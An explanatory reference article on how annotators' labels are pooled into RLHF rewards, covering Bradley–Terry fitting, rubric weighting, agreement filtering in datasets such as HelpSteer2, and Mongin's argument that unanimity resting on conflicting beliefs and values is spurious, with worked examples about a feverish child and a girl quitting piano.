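# When annotator agreement on individual criteria fails to justify an aggregate reward

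## How annotators' labels become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments of its output. Annotators read a model's responses and label them, for instance by picking the better of two. A developer turns the labels into a numerical reward, then trains the model to write responses that get a higher reward. Annotators are usually people, but another model can do the labeling.

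Several annotators often label the same response, and they may judge it on several criteria, such as accuracy and safety. To produce a reward, all these judgments have to be combined into one number. Economists and philosophers study this kind of problem in social choice theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces back to Condorcet and Borda in the eighteenth century. One branch deals with preferences (who ranks what above what) and another with judgments (which statements a group accepts as true). AI developers tend to treat agreement among annotators as a sign that a label is sound, but some results from both branches challenge that assumption. People can agree that one response is better while their reasons contradict each other, and they can agree on every criterion without settling the overall ranking.

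### From two responses to a reward

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a three-year-old who has had a fever for two days. Response A advises seeing a doctor today. Response B advises rest and fluids at home, and lists the warning signs that should prompt a visit. Three annotators compare the two, and two of them prefer A. (The example, here and below, and the arithmetic on it are this reference's own.)

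*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process of training a model from labels into four steps. Annotators rank responses, the developer pools the rankings where several people ranked the same thing, the developer builds a reward model from the pooled rankings, and the reward model is used to steer further training. For the fever pair, the developer might record only the majority judgment that A is better, or might keep the proportion, two thirds for A. The developer can also put all three labels into the training data unchanged, in which case they are still pooled when the reward model is fitted. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an implicit form of preference aggregation, and a "rather intransparent or flawed" one.

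A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, *r*. Annotators have supplied choices, though, and no numbers, so the developer needs a formula that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The right side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, applied to the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 for response A gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. A two-thirds share for A corresponds to a lead of about 0.69. Only the difference matters (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Adding 5 to both rewards changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 4 on the fever question may not be meaningfully higher than a score of 2 on some other question.

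Fitting the model means finding rewards under which the annotators' actual choices come out as probable as possible. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, did this by minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

over all the compared pairs, where σ is the same logistic function. The quantity is near zero when the preferred response already has a comfortable lead, and it grows when the reward model has the pair the wrong way round. Their annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which is economical, since one ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs.

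The formula rests on strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four, including that a single number determines preference and that it doesn't matter which annotator made the comparison. Real data often violate these assumptions.

In the last step, a second model, which users will eventually talk to, writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and training shifts the second model towards responses that score well. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the second model drifts from its starting point, to stop it from exploiting quirks of the reward model. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), drop the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. These methods still require a way to handle labels from three annotators on the same pair, and Coyne applies nearly all of his analysis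 to them too.

### Two poolings, in either order

An annotator who prefers A to B has reached an overall verdict, and has weighed accuracy against caution and clarity privately on the way there. A rubric brings that weighing into the open. It is a list of criteria with weights, and the simplest way to use it is to add up the weights of the criteria that a response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write this flat rubric score as

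$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion *j*, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1. In their experiments, on medical and scientific questions, one language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and another checked responses against them. An essential criterion had weight 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3.

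The flat score is still widely used, though it isn't obviously the best choice. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, call summing the points a common approach and propose a statistical replacement. *MetaRubric* (2026) starts from a weighted sum with an offset that lets some criteria count against a response. But Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest results overall by giving a judge model the whole rubric and asking for one rating, and they describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle.

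Once several annotators work through a rubric, the developer has two poolings to do, one across people and one across criteria. Here are three annotators' labels for response A, with the flat rubric score that each annotator's own labels would produce:

| | Accurate (weight 1.0) | Suitably cautious (0.7) | Easy to follow (0.3) | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
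| Annotator 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Annotator 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Suppose the developer pools the three annotators' values by taking the median. If the developer pools across criteria first, working along the rows, each annotator gets a score, and the median score is 0.85. If the developer pools across annotators first, working down the columns, the median of three yes-or-no labels is the majority label, so response A passes every criterion and the weighted sum is 1.00. The reward differs even though the labels, the weights and the method of pooling annotators are the same. The difference here is modest, but with other labels the order can reverse a verdict.

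Developers use both orders. Ordinary pairwise comparison pools criteria first, inside each annotator's head, and people second. HelpSteer2, a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, goes the other way. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three annotators score every response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a reward model to predict five numbers, one per criterion, and only then combined three of them into a single "goodness" score: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. The annotators had no hand in those weights. The researchers picked them because they best separated good responses from bad ones on a benchmark. (Helpfulness is also close to being an overall verdict in its own right, which makes HelpSteer2 a less than pure case of labelling by criterion.)

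*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that criterion labels for two responses, together with the rubric, determine which response scores higher, while a preference alone doesn't show which criteria the preferred response met. This is a reason to collect labels by criterion, but it doesn't settle how to pool them. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, allows pooling criterion by criterion in RLHF when each annotator's view of one criterion doesn't depend on how the response does on the others. The chapter adds that this condition often fails, since a very helpful response may carry some unavoidable risk of harm.

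### Preferences, beliefs and values

If all three annotators had preferred A, most people would agree that the group should prefer A too. The general rule is the Pareto principle, which requires the group to rank A above B if everyone prefers A to B. It is among the weakest principles of group choice, because it applies only when nobody disagrees. Kenneth Arrow made it a condition of his 1951 impossibility theorem, which covers rules for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He also required that the group's ranking of A against B depend only on how individuals rank those two. The only rules that meet all his conditions let a single person decide the group's ranking. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of later work is that the second requirement has to be relaxed, though the Pareto principle can usually be kept.

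In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a person's preferences depend on their beliefs and utilities. A belief is the probability the person gives to an event, and a utility is the value they give to an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The person prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

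Suppose an annotator thinks there is a 20% chance that the child has an infection that needs treatment today. Going to the doctor is worth 90 to this annotator whatever the cause of the fever, since the trip is a nuisance but the child is safe. Staying at home is worth 100 if the fever is harmless and 0 if it isn't. Response A then has an expected utility of 90, and response B has 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, so the annotator picks A. If the annotator thought the probability was 5% and held the same values, B's expected utility would be 95 and the annotator would pick B.

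The developer receives a label, "A is better" or "B is better", that already mixes the annotator's probability judgments with their values. Two annotators can give the same label even though their beliefs and values conflict, which is known as spurious unanimity.

### Agreement as a mark of quality

Developers routinely measure how much annotators agree. The crudest measure is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed 72.6% of the time and called this quite high for such a complex task. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 80% of items and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For ratings on a scale, a weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily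 than small ones.

When agreement is low, the usual remedies are better instructions and filtering. *HelpSteer2* describes both unusually openly. Weighted kappa for helpfulness began at 0.465. The researchers clarified the guidelines, added two more annotators when the first three disagreed widely, kept the three closest scores, and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. Kappa rose to 0.706. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples on which annotators still differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. In total, the researchers and their vendor discarded about half of the annotations. Wang and colleagues concede that some of the disagreement may have reflected real differences in taste rather than mistakes.

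The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, works in much the same way. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.89 across more than 40,000 comparisons, after excluding items with large disagreements, which they considered "overly subjective" or the result of annotators missing something important. They rightly credit the filtering for part of the high figure, since removing large disagreements raises measured agreement. Agreement is lower without such filters. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair, and classifies about 39% of the pairs as having diverging preferences. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Zeng and colleagues also asked every annotator for a sentence or two of justification, but the pooled label is a rounded average of the numerical scores and doesn't use the justifications.

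Filtering affects the tests for reward models too. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests models that judge responses to questions about images. For its general questions, three annotators said whether each of two responses was correct and which was better. The researchers rewrote the instructions to direct attention to major errors and omissions, which raised the rate of unanimous judgments on correctness from 0.61 to 0.75. They then discarded pairs if the annotators gave three different answers about which response was better, or if a majority found the two about equal. These steps may well have made the labels more accurate, but the filtering also means that, on these questions, the benchmark tests reward models only on pairs where a majority preferred one response.

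Some evidence goes against the habit. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, attempts to filter the data generally made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the annotators who agreed least did not help. Taking the most common label from three annotators did raise agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%. Coyne objects on different grounds, arguing that agreement is a sensible check when annotators are all trying to find the same answer but a poor one when their job is to represent a varied public.

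Labelling by criterion can produce high agreement without heavy filtering. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve groups of people, three annotators independently marked each criterion as met or not met. Each made 1,152 judgments, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 90% of them on average. The researchers used the majority label on each criterion as the standard for checking an automatic judge. A developer with similar figures would naturally feel justified in adding up the criteria and training on the total.

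Whether that confidence is justified depends on when annotators' agreement on an overall verdict justifies rewarding a model for it. It also depends on whether it is any better to have annotators label each criterion separately and pool those labels first.

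## Unanimous preferences that rest on conflicting reasons

Under the Pareto principle, if every annotator prefers the same response, the developer should prefer it too. The best-known argument against applying the principle automatically comes from the French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin, in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). He wrote the paper in 1997, and it had influenced other economists before a journal published it 18 years later. In their obituary, *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, Baccelli and Pivato (2020) credit him with coining the phrase "spurious unanimity".

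Mongin has in mind reflective people who can give good reasons for their preferences. The problem arises from how those reasons differ across the group.

### The argument from reasons

Mongin imagines an observer, such as a policymaker, who has to rank two options on behalf of a society. In reward model training, the developer has this role.

The observer needs a reason to rank one option above the other, and the fact that people prefer it is not by itself such a reason. Many preferences only express tastes. A taste for reading over exercise doesn't show that someone ought to read more or that libraries deserve more money, even if everyone shares it. Preferences don't reliably track people's welfare either. A smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though quitting would be better for them overall. So any weight the observer gives a preference has to come from the reasons behind it.

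Mongin argues that the Pareto principle belongs to an individualist tradition in which the observer works only from the individuals' preferences and their reasons for them. Suppose everyone prefers x to y, but for conflicting reasons. The preferences alone don't count as reasons, and the observer may not bring in another principle to choose between the conflicting reasons, so the observer can't reach a verdict. The group's agreement therefore doesn't oblige the observer to rank x first, though this doesn't show that y is better or that x is a bad choice.

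Unlike this observer, a developer can look up the facts, consult a specialist, or decide which values a model should follow. But a developer who then sides with the annotators is relying on something other than their agreement.

### The bridge

Mongin gives the example of a proposed bridge over a river between two countries, L and T. L is poor, with old crafts, gentle farming and a peaceful social life. T has grown rich quickly, but this has damaged its traditions and environment. An international organization will build the bridge as soon as the people of L agree, so cost isn't a factor.

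One group in L hopes and expects that the bridge will bring in enough goods, people and techniques from T to end L's way of life, which they consider backward. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it, because they think L is too small to interest T's businesses. Everyone in L wants the bridge, but Mongin denies that their unanimity gives the organization a reason to pay for it. Whichever group is right about the bridge's effects, the other will be disappointed. If the first group is right, the traditionalists will have helped to destroy the way of life they wanted to keep.

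### One label, two opposite reasons

Annotators can easily end up in the same position. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a twelve-year-old who wants to give up the piano. Response *a* advises letting her stop, and response *b* advises making her continue. Let E be the event that pressure backfires with this child. If E is true, she will come back to the piano if her parents leave her alone, and abandon it for good if they push. If E is false, pushing keeps her playing and leaving her alone ends it. Outcome *c* is that she still plays as an adult. Outcome *c′* is that she gives up music and spends the time on other things. (Mongin gives the construction in general form. The story and the numbers are this reference's own.)

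Annotator 1 thinks pressure probably does backfire, with a probability of 0.8, and would like her to keep playing, so *c* has a utility of 1 and *c′* a utility of 0. Annotator 2 gives E a probability of only 0.2, and thinks she would be happier without the piano, so *c* has a utility of 0 and *c′* a utility of 1. Response *a* leads to *c* if E is true and to *c′* otherwise, and response *b* does the reverse. The expected utilities are:

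- Annotator 1: *a* scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and *b* scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.
- Annotator 2: *a* scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and *b* scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

Both annotators label *a* as better by the same margin, but annotator 1 likes the advice because they expect it to keep the girl in music, while annotator 2 likes it because they expect it to lead her to quit.

A little algebra shows where the agreement comes from. If *p* is the probability that a person gives to E and *u* is the person's utility, then

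$$EU(a) - EU(b) = (2p - 1)\,\big(u(c) - u(c')\big)$$

The first factor is positive for someone who thinks E is more likely than not, and the second is positive for someone who prefers *c*. Both factors are positive for annotator 1 and negative for annotator 2, so the two disagreements cancel and the product is 0.6 for each annotator.

Mixing the annotators' views brings the disagreements back. This table gives the expected utilities for each combination of beliefs and values:

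| | Better if she plays on (annotator 1's values) | Better if she gives up (annotator 2's values) |
|---|---|---|
| E has probability 0.8 (annotator 1's belief) | *a* 0.8, *b* 0.2 | *a* 0.2, *b* 0.8 |
| E has probability 0.2 (annotator 2's belief) | *a* 0.2, *b* 0.8 | *a* 0.8, *b* 0.2 |

Someone with annotator 1's beliefs and annotator 2's values would choose *b*, as would someone with the opposite mixture. A good study could also end their agreement. If it persuaded both annotators that pressure backfires, annotator 2 would switch to *b*. If it persuaded them that it doesn't, annotator 1 would switch. They would disagree whenever they assigned the same probability to pressure backfiring, unless that probability was exactly one half.

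Metschl, in *Agents in Discord*, recounts a similar example from the economists Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel because each is 90% sure of winning. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, describe a group choosing the rule for a vote on an amendment. Both supporters and opponents accept a two-thirds threshold because each side believes that more than two-thirds of the voters agree with it. In both cases, an observer can tell that someone is mistaken without knowing who.

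### How often this can happen

Mongin works with the axioms of rational preference that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. He shows that under those axioms, spurious unanimity will arise over some pair of options whenever two people's probabilities differ and they rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite orders. It therefore doesn't require a rare coincidence like the one in the piano case, where the two people's probabilities for the relevant event fall on opposite sides of one half.

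An example with a die, again using this reference's own numbers, shows why. Suppose the annotators give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 to some event F, for instance that the girl will change schools next year. Both think F unlikely, so a bet on F alone won't produce the pattern. But let E be the event that F happens, or that F doesn't happen and a fair die shows a 1 or a 2. Annotator 1 gives E a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × ⅓ = 0.533, and annotator 2 gives it 0.2 + 0.8 × ⅓ = 0.467, so their probabilities are now on opposite sides of one half. With the same utilities as before, both will prefer an option that yields *c* if E happens and *c′* if it doesn't, by 0.533 to 0.467. Savage's axioms guarantee that something can always play the role of the die, because any event can be divided into parts as small as the argument needs.

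There are infinitely many such cases, and they are the source of Mongin's earlier theorem on the impossibility of pooling beliefs and values while always respecting unanimity. But the result covers every conceivable option, while annotators compare responses that a model has written, few of which resemble a bet on a school move and a die. The construction shows that a developer can't rule out spurious unanimity by assuming that annotators disagree only slightly about the facts. It gives no estimate of how many labels in a dataset are spurious, which depends on the prompts, the responses and the annotators.

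### Conflict without uncertainty

People can agree for conflicting reasons even when they share the same beliefs. In Mongin's second version of the story, everyone knows exactly what the bridge will do. It will end the traditional way of life and make things more convenient for the poor. The cynics want the old way of life gone but would rather not help the poor, who might then demand more political influence. The sentimentalists want to help the poor but would rather keep the old way of life. Each group likes one effect more than it dislikes the other, so both support the bridge.

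The equivalent for annotators is a response with two features on which their tastes are opposed. Say that response A is both more detailed and chattier than response B, by one unit each. Annotator 1 gives detail a weight of 2 and chattiness a weight of −1. Annotator 2 has the weights the other way round. The table shows how much each annotator would gain or lose, compared with B, from three possible changes (the example is this reference's own):

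| Change from response B | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More detailed only | +2 | −1 |
| Chattier only | −1 | +2 |
| Both (response A) | +1 | +1 |

Both annotators prefer A to B by 1, but each would like A better without the feature the other likes. They would also disagree about any response with only one of these features, and a reward model will have to score many such responses.

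Mongin thinks the observer shouldn't defer to the agreement here either. The observer has to decide whether the features are good or bad, and the Pareto principle doesn't help with that. He adds that an observer who ends up supporting the bridge must have adopted either the cynics' reasons or the sentimentalists'. This last claim seems wrong, because an observer could also support a shared preference as a fair compromise. The annotators' gains add up to 2 for response A and 1 for each of the one-sided changes, so the observer can prefer A without taking sides on chattiness. Such an observer does need a principle for comparing one annotator's gains with another's, and Mongin is right that the Pareto principle doesn't supply one.

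The version without uncertainty is also less troubling than the piano case, because nobody has made a mistake. Each annotator gets something they want on balance, and learning more facts would not make either of them regret it. Metschl mentions a similar pair from the philosopher Isaac Levi, a Catholic and a communist who both prefer a national health plan that prohibits abortion to no plan. Most people would call that a political bargain and see nothing spurious in it. Mongin notes that the economists who abandon the Pareto principle when probabilities differ still use it when probabilities are the same.

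### What counts as a reason

Calling an agreement spurious requires some way of telling when two people have the same reason. The annotators in the piano case share a reason if it is described loosely enough, since each could say, "This advice has an 80% chance of giving her the future I think is best." But with a fine enough description, hardly any two people ever share a reason, because one will put a probability at 0.80 and the other at 0.79.

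Mongin admits that the diagnosis depends on how one describes reasons. He takes his standard from expected utility theory, in which only probabilities and utilities can justify a choice. To avoid demanding identical numbers, he considers a restricted Pareto principle that applies when people agree on the relevant rankings, meaning which event is more likely and which outcome is better. By that test, annotators who give E probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and who both want the girl to keep playing, agree genuinely. (He goes on to reject even this version, because people with different private information can all be wrong about which event is more likely.)

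The ranking test can still reject agreements that look harmless. In *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2018) give an example with two states of the world. Person A assigns the first state a probability of 0.6, and person B assigns it 0.4. Option *g* gives A 20 in the first state and −10 in the second, and gives B −10 in the first and 20 in the second. The alternative gives both people 0. Each person expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 from *g*, so both prefer it. Mongin and Pivato class this agreement as spurious because A is hoping for the first state and B for the second.

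Levi proposed another test, which Metschl describes. Each person keeps their own utilities but recalculates using everyone else's probabilities, and the shared preference counts only if everyone still holds it. The piano case fails this test because the score for *a* drops from 0.8 to 0.2 when annotator 1 uses annotator 2's probability. The duel also fails. But Mongin and Pivato's own example passes, on this reference's calculation. With B's probabilities, A still expects 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 from *g*, and B expects 2 with A's. The option is like a bet in which the winner receives 20 and the loser pays only 10, which two people could sensibly accept even if they agreed that the odds were even. Levi's test seems the better guide to which agreements deserve suspicion, since it identifies those that exist only because people disagree about the facts.

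Any test of this kind has to choose a level of description. Annotator 2 places a high value on the girl giving up music. That might be a basic value, but it might also rest on a prediction that she would join a sports team and make friends. Mongin and Pivato report an argument by Hild, Jeffrey and Risse that a consequence under one description is an uncertain prospect under a more detailed one. An apparent conflict of values can therefore turn out, on further questioning, to be a conflict of beliefs. This matters for developers who collect written justifications, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* did, because a comment such as "better for the child" would fit both annotators' reasons in the piano case.

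Asking for more preferences may be an easier way to find out than asking for reasons. *Spurious unanimity revisited* (2026) argues that preferences may be enough, provided the observer looks beyond the single pair of options, which Arrow's conditions don't allow. A developer could ask both annotators to compare response B with a version that is chattier but no more detailed, and they would disagree. In the piano case, the developer could ask which outcome they would choose for the girl if they could be certain of it. If this is right, Mongin is correct that a unanimous preference between two responses isn't enough, but the missing information could be further preferences rather than reasons.

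### Different reasons that support each other

Mongin defines genuine unanimity as agreement on both the preference and the reasons for it, and calls all other unanimity spurious. He argues that spurious unanimity should be ignored because the reasons behind it conflict. But reasons can differ without conflicting, so his argument doesn't cover every case he calls spurious.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) that people may want to protect endangered species because they feel an obligation to nature, because the species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant may one day yield a medicine. One person could hold all three views and would then want protection all the more, whereas nobody could hold both annotators' views about the piano.

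Annotators often differ in this harmless way. One might give detail a weight of 2 and chattiness a weight of 0, while another does the reverse. Both then prefer the detailed, chatty response by 2, and neither would mind more of the feature the other values. The best defence of Mongin is to narrow the definition of spurious unanimity to cases where the reasons conflict. His argument still holds under that definition, but it covers fewer cases.

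Agreement can be better evidence when annotators reach it for different reasons. If one annotator checks a drug dose against a reference book and another recalculates it from the patient's weight, their shared verdict is more convincing than if both had used the same book. An article in the science magazine Mètode considers John and Anna, who judge independently and are each right a quarter of the time. The chance that both are right is 1/16, and the chance that both are wrong is 9/16, so a yes-or-no claim on which they agree is true one time in ten. If each were right three quarters of the time, these chances would swap, and their shared answer would be right nine times in ten.

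It would be natural to conclude that two annotators who reach the same label by different routes should increase a developer's confidence. When the routes conflict, though, they do nothing of the kind. Suppose for the sake of argument that both questions in the piano case have right answers, namely whether pressure backfires and whether the girl would be better off playing on. (Anyone who doubts that the second question has a right answer can replace it with the question of what she herself will later endorse.) All four combinations of answers are equally likely at the outset, and each annotator answers each question correctly three quarters of the time, independently. Response *a* is the better one if the answers are yes and yes, or no and no. This reference's calculation then gives:

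| What the developer knows | Probability that *a* is better |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| Both annotators chose *a* | 0.74 |
| Both chose *a*, with the same answers to both questions | 0.82 |
| Both chose *a*, with opposite answers to both questions | 0.50 |

An annotator picks the better response by being right on both questions or wrong on both, which has a probability of 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. If the developer sees only the labels, two such annotators who agree are right with a probability of 0.625² / (0.625² + 0.375²), or about 0.74. If the developer also sees that their answers match, each answer is correct with a probability of 0.9, and *a* is better with a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. But if their answers are opposed on both questions, they cancel out, and in this model the probability that *a* is better is 0.50, the same as with no label.

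### Settling without shared grounds

Agreement has uses besides serving as evidence, and a tradition in law and political philosophy defends agreeing on outcomes without agreeing on why. Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements". His examples include judges who, in the early 1990s, wanted to keep *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a constitutional right to abortion in the United States. Some thought courts should follow their precedents, while others saw the decision as protecting women's equality or privacy, or believed that bans wouldn't work. Sunstein also describes the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members couldn't agree on whether punishment should reflect what offenders deserve or aim to deter crime. They dropped the question and based their guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

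Sunstein sees large advantages in this. People with deep differences can decide cases quickly, live together, and avoid attacking each other's basic commitments, and those who lose a case don't also see their whole outlook rejected. Political philosophers have a parallel debate about what makes a law legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* distinguishes consensus theorists, who require reasons that citizens share or can at least access, from convergence theorists, who accept a law if each point of view provides its own good grounds for it. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* defends convergence but concedes that it is a minority position.

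These defences are strongest for people who know that they disagree and decide to compromise. Mongin allows for this by separating the Pareto principle, which is about preferences, from the democratic idea that a people may decide for itself. A unanimous vote for a president makes the choice legitimate, even if some voters acted tactically and preferred another candidate. But annotators who label responses separately typically don't know what the others chose or why, so they haven't accepted the result as a compromise.

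Sunstein himself warns that an agreement of this kind doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and that the sentencing guidelines may have preserved ignorance or prejudice from earlier cases. In the agreements he values most, the participants share some reasons, because they accept a modest explanation along with the result, whereas a pairwise label comes with no explanation.

The philosopher John Rawls asks for more common ground than Sunstein does. In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he hopes that people with opposing religious and moral doctrines will each affirm the same political conception of justice for their own reasons. He contrasts this with a "mere modus vivendi", which rests on interests that happen to coincide and can collapse when circumstances change. The agreement about the piano would likewise collapse as soon as the annotators learned whether pressure backfires.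 An overlapping consensus in labelling would be more like a written guideline that annotators with different moral outlooks all accept and apply, such as one that medical answers should say when to see a doctor. They would disagree about why the guideline is right but share it as a reason for their labels.

Metschl raises a harder objection. People might learn that their agreement rests on radically different beliefs and values and still insist on their choice, and it isn't obvious what entitles a planner to overrule them. If the two annotators were the girl's parents, they might hear each other's reasons and still let her stop, and a developer would have little standing to object. But the annotators are judging advice for another family, whose daughter will live with the result.

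## Why separate pooling of beliefs and values breaks unanimity

The two annotators in the piano case agree that the girl's parents should let her stop, but for conflicting reasons. A developer who discovers this could set their overall verdicts aside and ask each annotator how likely pressure is to backfire and how good each outcome would be. The developer could then pool the answers into one probability and one set of utilities, and use them to calculate which response is better.

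The calculation can contradict a verdict on which every annotator agrees, even though it uses their reasons. Economists have proved that if beliefs and values both differ, choosing better weights usually can't prevent this unless the group copies one of its members.

### When annotators disagree only about values

Separate pooling works if the annotators share the same probabilities. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a group whose members maximize expected utility and face lotteries with known odds. He assumed that the group also maximizes expected utility, and that it is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Mongin (1994) calls the resulting theorem one of the most fascinating of early social choice theory, and writes its conclusion as

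$$u = \sum_i a_i u_i + b$$

Here *u* is the group's utility, $u_i$ is member *i*'s utility, and the $a_i$ and *b* are constants. The group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant *b* that doesn't affect any ranking.

The proof starts from the indifference condition, which requires two options to get the same group score if they give every member the same expected utility. The score can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. Suppose a fair coin toss decides between two options. Each member's expected utility is halfway between their values for the two options, and the group's is also halfway between its values, because the group maximizes expected utility too. A rule that preserves these halfway points, and the weighted averages for any other odds, has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

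Other ways of pooling values will therefore break unanimity somewhere. Suppose both annotators in the piano case think pressure is as likely as not to backfire, so letting the girl stop has an expected utility of 0.5 for each. A third response, *d*, recommends one lesson a month, and both annotators are certain of the outcome and give it a utility of 0.4. Both prefer *a* to *d*. But a cautious developer might value each outcome at the lower of the two annotators' utilities. Playing on and giving up would then both be worth 0, since each is worth 0 to somebody, and *d* would win by 0.4 to 0. Averaging the utilities keeps *a* ahead, by 0.5 to 0.4. (The arithmetic in this section is this reference's own unless a source is named.)

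Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, but its main limitation here is that it assumes known odds. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) call that assumption rather restrictive in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, because people who all want peace and prosperity can still have very different views about how to get there.

### Pooling the piano labels

In the original piano case, annotator 1 puts the probability that pressure backfires at 0.8 and wants the girl to keep playing, while annotator 2 puts it at 0.2 and wants her to quit.

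Suppose the developer weights the annotators equally on both questions. The pooled probability is 0.5, and each outcome has a pooled utility of 0.5. Both responses then score 0.5, so the group is indifferent between them even though both annotators clearly prefer *a*.

The developer might have grounds for unequal weights. Perhaps annotator 1 did better on factual test questions, while annotator 2's values are closer to those of the chatbot's users. If annotator 1 has a weight of 0.6 on beliefs and 0.4 on utilities, the pooled probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Playing on has a pooled utility of 0.4 and giving up has 0.6. The scores are:

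- *a*: 0.56 × 0.4 + 0.44 × 0.6 = 0.488
- *b*: 0.56 × 0.6 + 0.44 × 0.4 = 0.512

The group now prefers *b*, which neither annotator does. Pooling has combined each annotator's beliefs with the other's values as well as their own, so the pooled score is a weighted average over four points of view:

| Beliefs from | Values from | Weight | Score for *a* | Score for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Annotator 1 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
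| Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Annotator 2 | Annotator 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Annotator 2 | Annotator 2 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Only the top and bottom rows are views that someone holds. The middle rows favour *b*, and they carry 0.52 of the weight.

If *w* is annotator 1's weight on beliefs and *v* is annotator 1's weight on values, the pooled lead of *a* over *b* is 0.6(2*w* − 1)(2*v* − 1). It is negative whenever one annotator has more than half the weight on beliefs and the other has more than half the weight on values. The developer could avoid the reversal by giving each annotator the same weight on beliefs as on values, but this only prevents it for this pair of responses. Suppose both annotators now value the monthly lesson, *d*, at 0.7. They still prefer *a*, which each rates at 0.8, but with *w* = *v* = 0.6 the pooled score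 of *a* is only 0.512, so *d* wins. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) uses a similar example, in which two people with opposed beliefs and tastes both rate a gamble highly, but a compromise outcome would suit them both.

For *a* to beat *d*, one annotator needs more than about 91% of the weight on both questions. If the annotators valued *d* at 0.79, the required weight would be about 99%, and it approaches 100% as the value of *d* approaches 0.8. The developer can therefore respect every agreement of this kind only by letting one annotator settle both the facts and the values.

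### The impossibility theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved a general version of this result in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They considered procedures in which the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. If all members hold the same belief, the group must adopt it. The group must also maximize expected utility and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. The only procedures that meet these conditions take the group's beliefs from a single member. The separation matters because a rule that pools beliefs without considering values has to work for whatever values the members have, including values that cancel out their disagreements about the facts.

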